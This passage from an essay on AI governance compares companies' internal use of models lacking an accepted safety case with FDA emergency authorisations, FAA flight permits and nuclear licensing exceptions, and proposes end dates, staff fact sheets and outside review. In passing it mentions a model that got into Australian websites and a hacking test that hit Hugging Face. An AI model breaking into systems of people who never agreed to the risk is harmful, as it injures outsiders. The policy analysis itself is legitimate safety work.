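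AI companies could easily make the same assumption. Staff who have used a model for months without serious trouble may start to treat that record as proof of safety, but the Nimrod flew for decades before fuel that overflowed during refuelling reached an exposed hot surface.

### What the arrangements have in common

Although the rules come from very different industries, they usually require an authority separate from the applicant, informed users, limits on use, and an end date or regular review.

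| Arrangement | Who allows the use | What they must find | Main limits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency authorisation | The FDA, after the health secretary's declaration | The product may be effective, its benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no adequate alternative | Information for recipients, monitoring, limits on distribution | When the emergency ends or the FDA revokes it |
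| Expanded access | The FDA, the manufacturer and an ethics board | The possible benefit justifies the risk | Usually one patient, with consent | Usually after the treatment |
| Special flight permit | The FAA | The aircraft can fly safely despite its defects | A stated purpose, route and crew | On the date in the permit |
| Experimental certificate | The FAA | The aircraft is fit for the stated purpose | Generally no paying passengers and no flights over crowded areas | After a fixed term for market surveys, but home-built aircraft may have no end date |
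| Nuclear plant with a faulty part | Plant operators, under the regulator's rules | There is a reasonable expectation that the safety system still works | Limits in the plant's licence | When the company repairs the part or has to shut down |
| Tolerable risk in Britain | The company, which the regulator can overrule | The risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Upper limits on the risk to workers and the public | When the risk is too high or the company neglects a reasonable precaution |

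AI practice differs most from these rules in who gives permission. A public agency decides whether an unapproved drug or a damaged aircraft may be used, but AI companies decide whether to use their own models internally, and most laws require them only to follow their own policies and report the risk. Even nuclear operators make the first judgement alone only within limits that somebody else set. The Nimrod's adviser was formally independent, but this didn't help because nobody working for the adviser read the reports. An outside authority for AI would need enough expert staff to read the reports it receives.

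Informing users is easier. Developers publish long accounts of the models they release, and their employees probably know more about an internal model's faults than the public does. But employees may find it hard to refuse a model their project depends on, whereas the FDA must tell people that they can refuse an emergency product. A company could at least give its staff a short list of the model's known faults and the remaining doubts in its safety case, like the fact sheet that comes with an emergency medicine.

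AI companies do best at limiting use, through isolation, monitoring and selective access. But a special flight permit covers a stated purpose and route, while internal deployment at OpenAI covers employees' ordinary work. A company could copy the FAA's permit application almost word for word. Before staff got a model, the company's managers would write down its purpose, the systems it could reach, who would supervise it, every known gap in its safety case and the restrictions that made up for those gaps.

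The FDA's requirement that there be no adequate alternative would be much harder for an AI company to meet. Employees usually have the previous model, which the company has already judged safe enough for them. A manager would have to explain why the older model could not do the job, and its being slower would be a poor reason to claim an emergency. Studying the new model's faults would be a good reason, as would helping defenders fix software before attackers get similar tools. A company that wants the new model to speed up its ordinary research would need a different justification.

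Few companies set an end date on permission to use a model. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case had a four-month limit, but OpenAI's published description of internal deployment gives no end date. Anthropic's 14-day wait delays the start of one use but does not limit how long it lasts. A company could adopt a version of the FDA's one-year rule with a shorter period, because AI models change quickly. If staff were still using a model after three months without an accepted safety case, managers would have to explain in writing what was missing and when they expected to supply it, or withdraw the model.

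### Where the comparison is weak

A patient who takes an experimental drug has agreed to the risk and will bear most of the harm if the drug fails. But AI models can harm people who have not agreed to the risk. Hugging Face did not consent to OpenAI's hacking test, and the users of the Australian websites had probably never heard of the model that got into those sites. A fact sheet for employees would not have helped Hugging Face or those users.

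Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because an accident can hurt people who live near a plant and never chose the risk. Governments have given a public regulator the power to refuse permission for a plant, rather than asking every neighbour for consent. British limits allow a much lower risk for the public than for workers. By the same principle, an AI company that uses a model whose safety case it has not accepted should keep the risk to outsiders well below the risk it allows for its own staff.

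The older industries also know much more about how their products fail. A mechanic can judge, from decades of repairs and accidents, whether an aircraft with a cracked wing panel will survive one short flight. When the FDA authorises products before an emergency, it expects most of those that qualify to be mature, with safety data and advanced tests of whether they work. Nobody has comparable experience with a new AI model, and the next model may fail differently.

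These exceptions usually start from an accepted standard, too. A damaged airliner was airworthy before the damage, so its owner can list exactly how it falls short of the standard. In the nuclear plant, one part is in doubt while the rest matches an approved design. An AI developer without an accepted safety case has nothing comparable to start from, so its list of known gaps may leave out the most important one.

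Safety cases have uncertain benefits even in older industries. Sujan et al. (2016) report criticism that poor safety cases contributed to accidents by encouraging box-ticking. An AI company cannot assume that copying the nuclear industry's documents will make its models as safe as nuclear plants.

AI's short record is a reason to be more cautious about using a doubtful model at all. It isn't a reason to avoid copying end dates or the duty to report harm, which are most useful when nobody knows how a product will fail. The FDA requires manufacturers of unapproved emergency products to monitor harmful effects because it expects to learn of harms that did not show up in trials. AI developers could start building a similar record by sending an outside body their unpublished figures on staff use.
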